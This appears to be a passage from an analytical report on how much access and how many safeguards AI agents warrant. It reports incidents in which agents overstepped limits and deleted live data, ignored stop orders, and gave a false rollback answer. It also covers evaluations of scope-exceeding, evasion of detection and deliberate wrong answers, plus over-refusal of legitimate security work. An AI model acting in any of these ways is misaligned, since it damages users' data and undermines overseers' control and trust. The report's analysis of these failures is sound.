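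No single test is likely to cover all this. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, data from actual use, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. If a simulation and a month of drafts reviewed by clerks give similar success rates, the shop has much better reason to rely on either.

### Why a high score is not enough

An assistant needs a success rate that is high enough and trustworthy enough before it uses a potentially harmful tool unsupervised, but that rate does not show that it will stay within its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can do well on their own measures, being consistent, robust and well calibrated, while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. They warn against using good reliability scores to justify premature deployment.

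The incidents of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, showed that highly capable agents can go well beyond what their developers authorised. In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. The same model has the top ITBench-AA score for diagnosing failures, so a buyer who ranked models by that score would have picked it first.

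GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, which suggests that greater ability need not make this problem worse. But this result comes from the developer's own evaluation, and good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and warned that if later models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, this may be because they have learned to avoid detection.

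### Checks before using a score

The shop can catch most of these problems before it uses a score to decide about the refund tool.

1. Two clerks should work through the test tickets separately, with the same information and tools as the assistant. Where they disagree with each other or with the answer key, the shop should correct the ticket or clarify the policy. The reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* found that 101 of its 580 tasks needed correction, and a person also completed selected tasks that the tested models had failed in every trial. A language model can help to find suspect tickets but shouldn't have the last word. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the τ-bench airline tasks, 12 of which Kirgis and colleagues judged sound.

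2. This review should come before the assistant takes the test. If the shop waits and strikes out only faulty tickets that the assistant failed, while keeping the ones it passed by luck, the score will be too high.

3. The shop should run the test on a dummy assistant that does nothing, and on another that returns every record it can read. If either scores well, the checks need tightening.

4. The real assistant should take the test with the same model version, prompt, tools and conversation limits that it will have at work. If the shop uses somebody else's testing software, it should first try to reproduce a known result. The Center for AI Safety did this with a published GPT-5.4 score, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, and also found and fixed several faults in the testing framework.

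5. Somebody should read the records of successes as well as failures. If 30 successes picked at random all turn out to be genuine, the shop can be 95% confident that no more than about one in ten is hollow.

6. The shop should add rare and awkward cases on purpose, then weight each kind of ticket by how often it occurs in real work.

7. It should write down the date and the model version beside the score, and repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, tools or returns policy changes.

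8. A separate test should include requests that the assistant cannot complete within its limits, such as a refund above the permitted amount. It passes only if it stops and hands the request to a clerk.

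## Incidents: what each assistant could reach and what was known of its ability

The shop can test its assistant before giving it the refund tool. The people in the best-known incidents mostly relied on weaker evidence, such as success on easier work or a model's general reputation. Five incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 have enough of a public record to reconstruct. None involved an attacker, and in each an agent apparently damaged something that its job gave it no reason to touch. The evidence varies in quality, from a hosting company's technical account to a Reddit post that is no longer online.

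### Replit's code freeze

Replit is an online service whose agent writes and runs programs that users describe in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. Nine days in, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live production database. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

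Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but no software enforced it. The agent was working on the development version of the app, where people try out changes, but could write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces. Replit then began giving apps separate databases for development and live use, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only development data.

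Lemkin had watched the agent build software for more than a hundred hours. He must have learned something about how well it wrote code, but those hours did not test whether it would leave a database alone when told to. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

The data was recovered, though accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, and that he then recovered the data manually. SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin therefore had a way to undo the damage, and the agent's false answer nearly kept him from using it.

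SaaStr describes the assistant's false answer as part of an attempt to conceal the deletion, while Replit attributed it to hallucination. The incident belongs with rogue agents, where Sotiropoulos and colleagues put it, if the assistant was concealing the deletion, and with unreliable agents if it was hallucinating. The false answer alone is consistent with both explanations, and separate databases would have protected Lemkin in either case.

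### Amazon's Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent made by Amazon. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, a summary of press reports, describes Kiro as "reportedly" implicated. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

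Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, Amazon also said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the error but says that no person did.

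The two sides disagree less about access than they appear to. In its statement, Amazon attributes the problem to a misconfigured *role*, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, which means somebody had granted the wrong permissions. Over-permissive deployment is always a mistake by the people who set up the access, so calling the problem "user error, not AI" does not rebut that charge and comes close to admitting it.

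Amazon's comparison with human engineers deserves more weight, but Amazon has not published figures on how often engineers and Kiro delete an environment when using the same role. If the rates are equal, the role is the whole problem. But a flaw in a role does harm only when somebody uses it, so an agent that works faster or resorts to drastic repairs more readily would trigger it sooner.

It is also unclear how much autonomy Kiro had. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so somebody had either changed that setting or approved the action. An article archived by the AI Incident Database claims that a human engineer's change would normally have needed a colleague's approval and that Kiro's did not. The article is a weak source, but Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.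 A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the interruption, whether Kiro or a person was using it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue's case is the only one of the five in which the deployer has described trying the same job beforehand. Yue is Director of Alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users connect to their own accounts. It had sorted a small "toy inbox" for weeks without trouble. She then gave it access to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

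The agent started deleting emails. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes Yue's screenshots of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued, and its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. Afterwards the agent reported that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds" of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. People can usually recover trashed and archived mail, so the lasting loss may have been small.

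Yue's explanation is *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the software around the model replaces earlier text with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says the summary left out her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction only in the chat, not in OpenClaw's memory file, which survives compaction.

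Suppose a session triggers compaction with probability c, and compaction then loses the instruction with probability f. The session fails in this way with probability cf. On the toy inbox c was practically zero, so the agent would have passed however large f was, even over another year of trials. On the real inbox c was close to one, so the failure rate was close to f. Yue's trials were genuine evidence of how the agent handled the toy inbox, but they gave little information about f.

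She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the incident she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she told one questioner she might have missed something.

The agent needed only read access to suggest what to delete, and with that access alone it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction. Yue presumably meant to let it carry out the deletions once she had approved them. For that, she would have needed software that held each deletion until she agreed, because an instruction in the chat could not enforce this.

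### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) doing routine work in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

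To delete the volume, the agent needed a *token*, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Railway's system accepted the request and in nine seconds deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the live database.

Crane and Railway are probably describing the same token, but Crane describes it by its intended use and Railway by its permissions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says that he made the token for adding and removing web addresses, had no idea that it could delete anything, and found that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes an account-wide token, the broadest kind that Railway issues, and says that narrower ones existed, down to a single environment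 of a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have made a safer token. According to The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, even the narrowest Railway token can do anything within its environment. A token for changing the live service's web addresses could therefore also delete its volumes. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent, but assuming the addresses belonged to the live service, it would not have done the job Crane made his token for. On that assumption, narrower tokens existed, as Railway says, but Crane is right that none suited his purpose. The surest precaution would have been to keep the token out of the agent's reach, since the agent's task in staging did not require one.

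Crane wrote his post about thirty hours after the deletion, when the loss looked permanent. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the latest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental firms on a Saturday morning, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway has since added the delay to the older route that the agent used.

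Crane stresses that he was using the most capable model on the market and had given it explicit safety rules. That is evidence of general ability, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave when a login failed and a stronger credential was within reach. The behaviour was not unusual, since some models in ToolPrivBench also switched to a more powerful tool after a temporary error. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying "We have evals for this", and Abdelwahab says that Railway continuously tests the agent built into its own product, but it was Cursor's agent that deleted the database.

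### Ten good jobs and 48,218 lost files

The evidence is weakest for the September 2026 incident. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* bases its account on a developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The developer had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. It was supposed to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone.

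Ten of the jobs went smoothly. The other required a new copy of a testing environment that contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the old environment, it followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. In less than two minutes it deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 live files and only about 7,300 that should have been deleted.

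The deletion also destroyed most of the project's Git repository, which stored earlier versions that the developer could have used to rebuild the files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were gone. He had no copy on another machine, and other Reddit users mostly blamed him for that.

Ten successes in ten attempts would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%, even if the ten jobs had been a random sample of such work. The ten jobs also differed from the one that failed, and unless one of them involved deleting folders full of junctions, they provided almost no information about it. If all eleven ran side by side, the developer didn't have the ten results when he started the eleventh.

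His instructions ruled out touching the originals, but the agent's account evidently had permission to delete them. If the account had been able to read the originals but change only the copies, the deletions would have failed with error messages.

### Whether access exceeded measured ability

| Agent | What the job needed | What the agent could also do | Earlier evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
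| Replit's agent | Change an app in development | Delete the live database | Nine days of building the app |
| Kiro | A change to one service | Delete its environment | None made public |
| OpenClaw | Read mail and suggest deletions | Trash and archive the mail | Weeks on a small inbox |
| Cursor | Routine work in staging | Delete live storage with a token it found | The model's general reputation |
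| Claude Code | Read originals and change copies | Delete the originals | Ten other repair jobs, perhaps run at the same time |

In every row, the access in the third column exceeds what the job in the second column needed, although for Kiro this depends on the press account of what it did. Least privilege would have ruled out the extra access without any test of ability. These cases are therefore good evidence for the need ceiling but much weaker evidence for the reliability ceiling.

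Nobody in the five cases seems to have measured how often the agent made the kind of mistake that caused the damage. Commentators who conclude that an agent had more access than its ability justified usually infer this from the loss, but a single failure is weak evidence for that conclusion. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of jobs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand jobs, and the press will hear only about the failure.

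As far as anyone has reported, no test supported letting the agents at Replit and PocketOS delete live data, and that is enough to call their access over-permissive. It doesn't mean that anyone had measured the agents' ability and found it too low.

General benchmarks only partly fill the gap in what was known about an assistant's ability. The low ITBench scores of 2025 were a reason for caution at Amazon, but they came from other agents, and a low average is weak evidence of how a particular product would handle a particular change.

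Yue's case does not fit the simple version of the claim well. The access she gave the agent was roughly in line with what she had observed, since it had done the job properly for weeks. Her mistake was treating the small inbox as a fair test of the large one, so the incident is more an example of a poor test than of an ignored one.

### Missing backups and unclear instructions

Readers who blame a lack of backups have a strong case for the 48,218 files, since a copy on another machine would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience. A lack of backups explains less of the other incidents. Replit had a working rollback. Railway had disaster backups, yet the rental firms still spent a Saturday without their bookings. Backups also don't help while a service such as Cost Explorer is down.

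Backups and access overlap as explanations. In the shop's formula, a backup lowers L, the average loss from a harmful failure, and so lowers the success rate the assistant needs. The power to delete files can be tolerable when the owner can restore them in ten minutes but reckless when he can't. A deployer should not count on a backup that the agent can also delete. The developer lost a backup this way when the agent deleted the Git history, and Crane thought the same had happened to him.

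Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation, because Lemkin's freeze, Yue's order to wait and the developer's order to leave the originals alone were all clear enough for a person to follow.

The PocketOS case is less clear-cut. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the storage volume, it wrote what he calls a confession, which quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover the deletion, because the agent used Railway's system, not Git. The agent also cited a rule against guessing, which did cover it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports only that the agent ignored a safeguard against destructive or irreversible actions, which makes the instruction sound broader than the quoted text.

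The confession deserves little weight as evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, including any rules it finds there. The explanation may be right, but Replit's agent was just as fluent when it wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion. The log of requests that Railway received is better evidence of what the agent did, but nobody has comparable evidence of why it did it.

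Clearer wording might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but it would not have helped Yue if compaction removed the instruction. In all five cases, withholding the relevant permission from the agent would have prevented the incident regardless of the wording. This is the main reason to treat access as the more useful explanation, even where others are also true.

### Why press reports cannot give a failure rate

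A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Let k be the number of incidents that reach the press, r the share of all incidents that do so, and n the number of jobs that agents carried out. The rate is then

k / (rn)

Outsiders can see only k, the number of incidents that became public, which is five here. Two invented sets of figures show how widely the actual incident rate could vary. If agents did 100 million comparable jobs and one incident in ten became public, there were 50 incidents, or one in every two million jobs. If they did a million jobs and one incident in a thousand became public, there were 5,000 incidents, or one in every 200 jobs. Both sets of figures are consistent with the same five public incidents, though the second rate is ten thousand times the first.

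The stories that reach the press are also not a fair sample. The press is more likely to report a safety researcher losing control of her own agent than a clerk finding three wrong refunds. An agent that lacks permission to delete a live database gets an error message when it tries, and usually nobody writes about it. Publicised deletions will therefore almost all involve agents with broad access, even if agents with narrow access attempt deletions just as often. The cases can't show how often broad access leads to harm, but they do show how it makes harm possible, because none of these agents could have destroyed anything that its permissions protected.

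Reports can also be wrong or out of date. Mallett's article states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is another company's product that was using Anthropic's model. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. A researcher who counted incidents from such entries would overstate the permanent losses.

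Sometimes it isn't certain that an agent was involved. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" at the production company and said that AI was not the cause, while its programme director pointed to a failed backup, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* includes "reportedly" but then states as fact that an agent wiped the season. Because nobody has confirmed the agent's involvement on the record, the case should not count as an agent's failure.

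Security vendors publish larger collections. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Before relying on the number, a deployer would want to know what counted as damage, whether anyone had confirmed the agent's part in each case, and whether several reports of one event were counted separately. Even an accurate count would give only the number of incidents, which isn't enough to calculate how often agents fail.

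Docker, whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, has published a series called "Coding Agent Horror Stories", based on serious incidents from October 2024 to February 2026. The Japanese trade publication @IT summarises its six categories. They mix mistakes such as Replit's with attacks, including hidden instructions in emails and malicious extensions, so the total is a poor guide to what unreliable agents do when no one is attacking them. @IT also reports as fact that Kiro judged it best to delete the live environment and rebuild it, an account Amazon disputes.

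A deployer can learn more from its own records. The shop knows how many tickets its assistant handled, and if clerks check a random sample of them, it can estimate how many went wrong, including those no customer complained about.

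## The opposite error: restrictions tighter than the capability justifies

A deployer can restrict an assistant too tightly for years without finding out. If clerks check a sample of tickets, the shop learns how often its assistant fails, but not what it could have done with more access. A wrong refund angers a customer, but nobody would notice that a clerk had to release a correct one by hand.

Over-mitigation takes two forms. In one, the deployer withholds tools or freedom that the assistant has shown it can handle. For example, the shop might keep its 97% assistant on drafting, at a cost of $810 per 1,000 tickets. In the other, the deployer guards against a dangerous ability that the model lacks. Suppose the shop sells garden supplies, and its assistant runs on a small model that couldn't give anyone useful help with a chemical weapon. A filter that blocks every question about pesticides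 would keep customers from getting advice about greenfly without preventing any attacks.

The second kind of guard is usually called a *safeguard*. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, and *classifiers*, which are separate programs that check requests or replies and block some of them. The model's developer normally installs these safeguards. The shop can give its assistant the refund tool whenever it likes, but if the developer's safeguards are too strict, the shop may have to ask for an exemption or change models.

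### Why low scores point in opposite directions

A low score on useful work is a reason to give an assistant less access, because an assistant that handles refunds, for example, does damage when it fails. But a low score is a reason for lighter safeguards when it comes from a *dangerous-capability test*, which measures whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network, because instructions for a weapon do damage only if they work.

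In the shop's formula, the expected loss from failures, (1 − p)hL, shrinks as the success rate rises. The expected harm from misuse is mcD, where m is the number of people who try to do harm with the model's help, c is the chance that its help turns a failure into a success, and D is the damage. This harm grows with the model's ability. A safeguard that stops a share s of the attempts prevents smcD of it, which is zero if c is zero, even when the safeguard stops every attempt.

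A weak model may score badly on both tests of useful abilities and tests of dangerous ones, in which case it should have fewer tools and lighter safeguards. Some abilities are both useful and dangerous. Security engineers and attackers both look for flaws in software, so a high score at finding them is a reason to give engineers more access and to guard more carefully against everyone else.

| | Over-permissive deployment | Withheld access | Needless safeguards |
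|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Wrong refunds, deleted records, or nothing at all until the first loss | Clerks approve almost every draft unchanged; approvals pile up | The model refuses harmless requests; users reword them or leave |
| Costs | Damage to customers, money and records | Staff time, delays, work left undone | Questions unanswered, users lost, legitimate research slowed |
| Deciding test | Success rate and share of harmful failures on realistic work | The same test | Dangerous capability without safeguards, and refusals of harmless requests with them |
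| Result that shows the error | Success rate below the threshold for the access granted | Success rate above the threshold for broader access | Little dangerous capability, but many harmless requests refused |

Signs that an assistant is too tightly restricted can have other explanations. If clerks approve 99 of 100 drafts unchanged, the assistant may be reliable, or the clerks may have stopped reading them.

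### Dangerous capability and refusal

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test each model twice. The *pre-mitigation* test measures what harm the model could help with, using a version without safeguards that refuses nothing. The *post-mitigation* test measures how often the version with safeguards refuses dangerous requests. Each result can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

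| Dangerous capability | Refusal of dangerous requests | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Minimal risk; probably safe even if anyone can download and modify the model |
| None found | Weak | Possibly safe to deploy, but more capable successors will need stronger safeguards |
| Found | Strong | Possibly safe on the company's own servers, if it stops people from stealing the model or removing its safeguards |
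| Found | Weak | Stronger safeguards needed before any deployment |

One could interpret the first combination as over-mitigation, because the model has strong safeguards but no dangerous capability for them to restrict. Bowen and colleagues don't use that term, and they regard this combination as the safest of the four. Refusing to help with a chemical weapon does honest users very little harm, so the combination is over-mitigation only if the safeguards also block harmless requests or are expensive to run. The four-way scheme covers neither possibility.

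Bowen and colleagues want developers to test safeguards even on models with no dangerous capability, because the results show whether the same methods are likely to work on a later model that has some. They think this justifies further testing even if a developer needs only one good argument for safety and has already shown that the model can't do harm. This is a convincing reason to test strong safeguards on a harmless model, but a weaker reason to impose them on all its users, because a developer can measure refusals in the laboratory and then release the model with lighter safeguards.

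Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. To measure refusal, they turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests | Combination if 60% is the danger line | Combination if 80% is the danger line |
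|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Dangerous, weak refusal | Not dangerous, weak refusal |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Dangerous, strong refusal | Not dangerous, strong refusal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusal | Not dangerous, strong refusal |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusal | Not dangerous, strong refusal |

Moving the line from 60% to 80% makes o1's safeguards look unnecessary, even though o1 itself hasn't changed. A claim of over-mitigation therefore depends on how well the line is justified. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the researchers' own summary, calls the 60% line arbitrary and purely illustrative. A multiple-choice score is also a rough measure of a model's ability to help make a weapon.

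### Refusals of harmless requests

Researchers have measured over-refusal for several years by giving models requests that sound dangerous but aren't. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls refusing such harmless requests the "complementary failure mode" to helping with harmful ones. OR-Bench, published in 2024, is one of the best-known collections of these requests, and some current models still have trouble with its harder part.

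Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks in August 2026, of which the benchmarks' makers had labelled 5,914 benign. A reply counted as a refusal only if two models from other companies both judged it to be one. The older benchmarks have become too easy. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the benign prompts in XSTest, an older benchmark, compared with between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer one.

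OR-Bench-Hard falls between the two. The table sets its results beside two collections of harmful requests, which the models should refuse.

| Model | Refused, OR-Bench-Hard (benign) | Refused, StrongREJECT (harmful) | Refused, HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 94.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, including classifier blocks | 23.6% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
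| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

Models that refuse more harmless requests also tend to refuse more harmful ones, so some over-refusal seems to be the price of caution. But the price varies a lot. Haiku 4.5 refused 13.5 percentage points more of the benign requests than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in return refused 0.4 points more of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 6.8 points more of those in HarmBench. (GPT-5.6 Sol's figures leave out requests that OpenAI's systems blocked before the model could answer, so they understate its protection somewhat.)

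Most of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from a classifier, which stopped 17.4% of the prompts. The model itself refused another 6.2%. A deployer can sometimes get a different answer from the model by giving it more context, but Jordan notes that nothing in the conversation can change the classifier's decision. Anyone measuring refusals should find out which of the two is responsible before trying to fix them.

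They should also read the replies rather than rely on a search for typical refusal phrases. Jordan found that such a search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, compared with 20.9% when the judges read its replies, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. The same search missed more than a third of Opus 5's refusals, which tend to be conversational.

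These benchmarks use prompts chosen to be likely to provoke refusals, so Opus 5's 24% refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard doesn't mean that it turns away a quarter of ordinary users. The results also don't show that its safeguards are unnecessary, because a model that could really help with a weapon needs safeguards even if they sometimes block a harmless question.

Refusals can also drive users away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of real conversations with 15 models. A model's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. Of the 13 combinations of model and data set with enough data, seven showed that users were clearly less likely to continue after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. The largest fall was for the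 original GPT-4 of March 2023. Kireyev also cites a 2025 study by Pasch, based on about 50,000 votes by people comparing two models' answers. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for other answers.

Both studies measure how much refusals reduce engagement or approval, not how many refusals were mistakes. Kireyev looked only at prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, and some users presumably left because the model had rightly refused to help them. The method also assumes that nothing apart from the prompt's content and riskiness affected both the refusal and the user's next step. The models are old, so a firm should repeat the measurement on its own logs.

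### Security staff and cyber safeguards

Over-refusal is a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in most fields, because defenders have to handle the same malicious code as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but three models refused 12.2% of them on average. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing the gaps an attacker could use), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none about reading logs.

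Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. The overall rate implies that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so roughly 250 of the 291 refused requests did not. This fits the paper's finding that the general meaning of a request predicted refusals far better than keywords did. Rewording requests to avoid alarming terms would probably have helped only a minority of the students.

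Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make it refuse more often. It refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, against 11.6% of others. When the researchers removed the statement of authorisation, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model has some reason to distrust such claims, since an attacker can make them too.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals and detected them by matching text patterns, a type of method that gave misleading results in Jordan's data. Their warning about agents remains more relevant. A student can reword a refused request, but an agent that meets a refusal halfway through a repair may stop, and may even report the job as done.

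The problem persisted in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial providers' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on their own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

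*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes the American models' guardrails in its headline as "stymying" the defence. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a security vendor, writes that changing models delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay and says that the analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case shows that the safeguards were too strict for one legitimate user with an urgent need, but not that they were too strict for the public, some of whom would use the same help to break into computer systems.

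Developers can relax safeguards for particular users instead of for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes giving verified medical researchers, for example, a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Anthropic already lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. These schemes check who somebody is before the conversation starts, so they don't rely on claims that anyone can type. A security team that can't get an exemption can follow Cisco Talos' advice to measure how often its main model refuses its requests and keep a second model ready for those requests. It would then need its own limits on who can use the second model, and for what.

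### Freedom that agents don't use

The studies of refusal concern what models will write. There is much less evidence on the other form of over-mitigation, giving an agent less access or freedom than it could handle. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were giving existing models more to do. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session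 fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. It supports this by comparing the longest turns, which last 42 minutes, with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours, though it acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The contrast disappears if one uses METR's 80% horizon for the same model, which is 27 minutes.

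Turns may also be short because the tasks are small. A one-line change doesn't take 45 minutes, so a median of 45 seconds may reflect what people ask for more than how far they trust the agent. To show that users give the agent too little freedom, Anthropic would need to randomly assign some of them more autonomous settings and compare harmful failures between the groups. The figures from its own staff come closer to this, since success rose as intervention fell, but the models and the product were improving over the same months.

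As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. New users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic uses this to argue that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because the rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and gains from lighter rules, but a rule that treats reading a file the same as deleting a database would waste most of its approvals.

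The same product can have too much supervision on some tasks and too little on others. People seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks sent through Anthropic's public service, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude judged both complexity and human involvement, and tended to overestimate involvement. If the pattern is real, people check most closely where errors are easiest to spot, partly because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. The pattern also fits the broad allow-rules that many Claude Code users write for themselves. A firm may require approval for every calendar entry while one of its programmers runs an agent with the checks switched off.

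### The case for precaution

A low score on a dangerous-capability test may understate what the model can do, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. Bowen and colleagues note that someone may later find a better prompt or build better software around the model. They recommend treating such scores as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. The concern is realistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol improved when two settings were changed and o3 deliberately gave wrong answers.

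Tests of useful work can also understate ability, but that error leads to too much caution. If the shop underestimates its assistant, clerks do some unnecessary work. Underestimating a model's knowledge of biology is more dangerous, because people could die if the developer removes the safeguards as a result.

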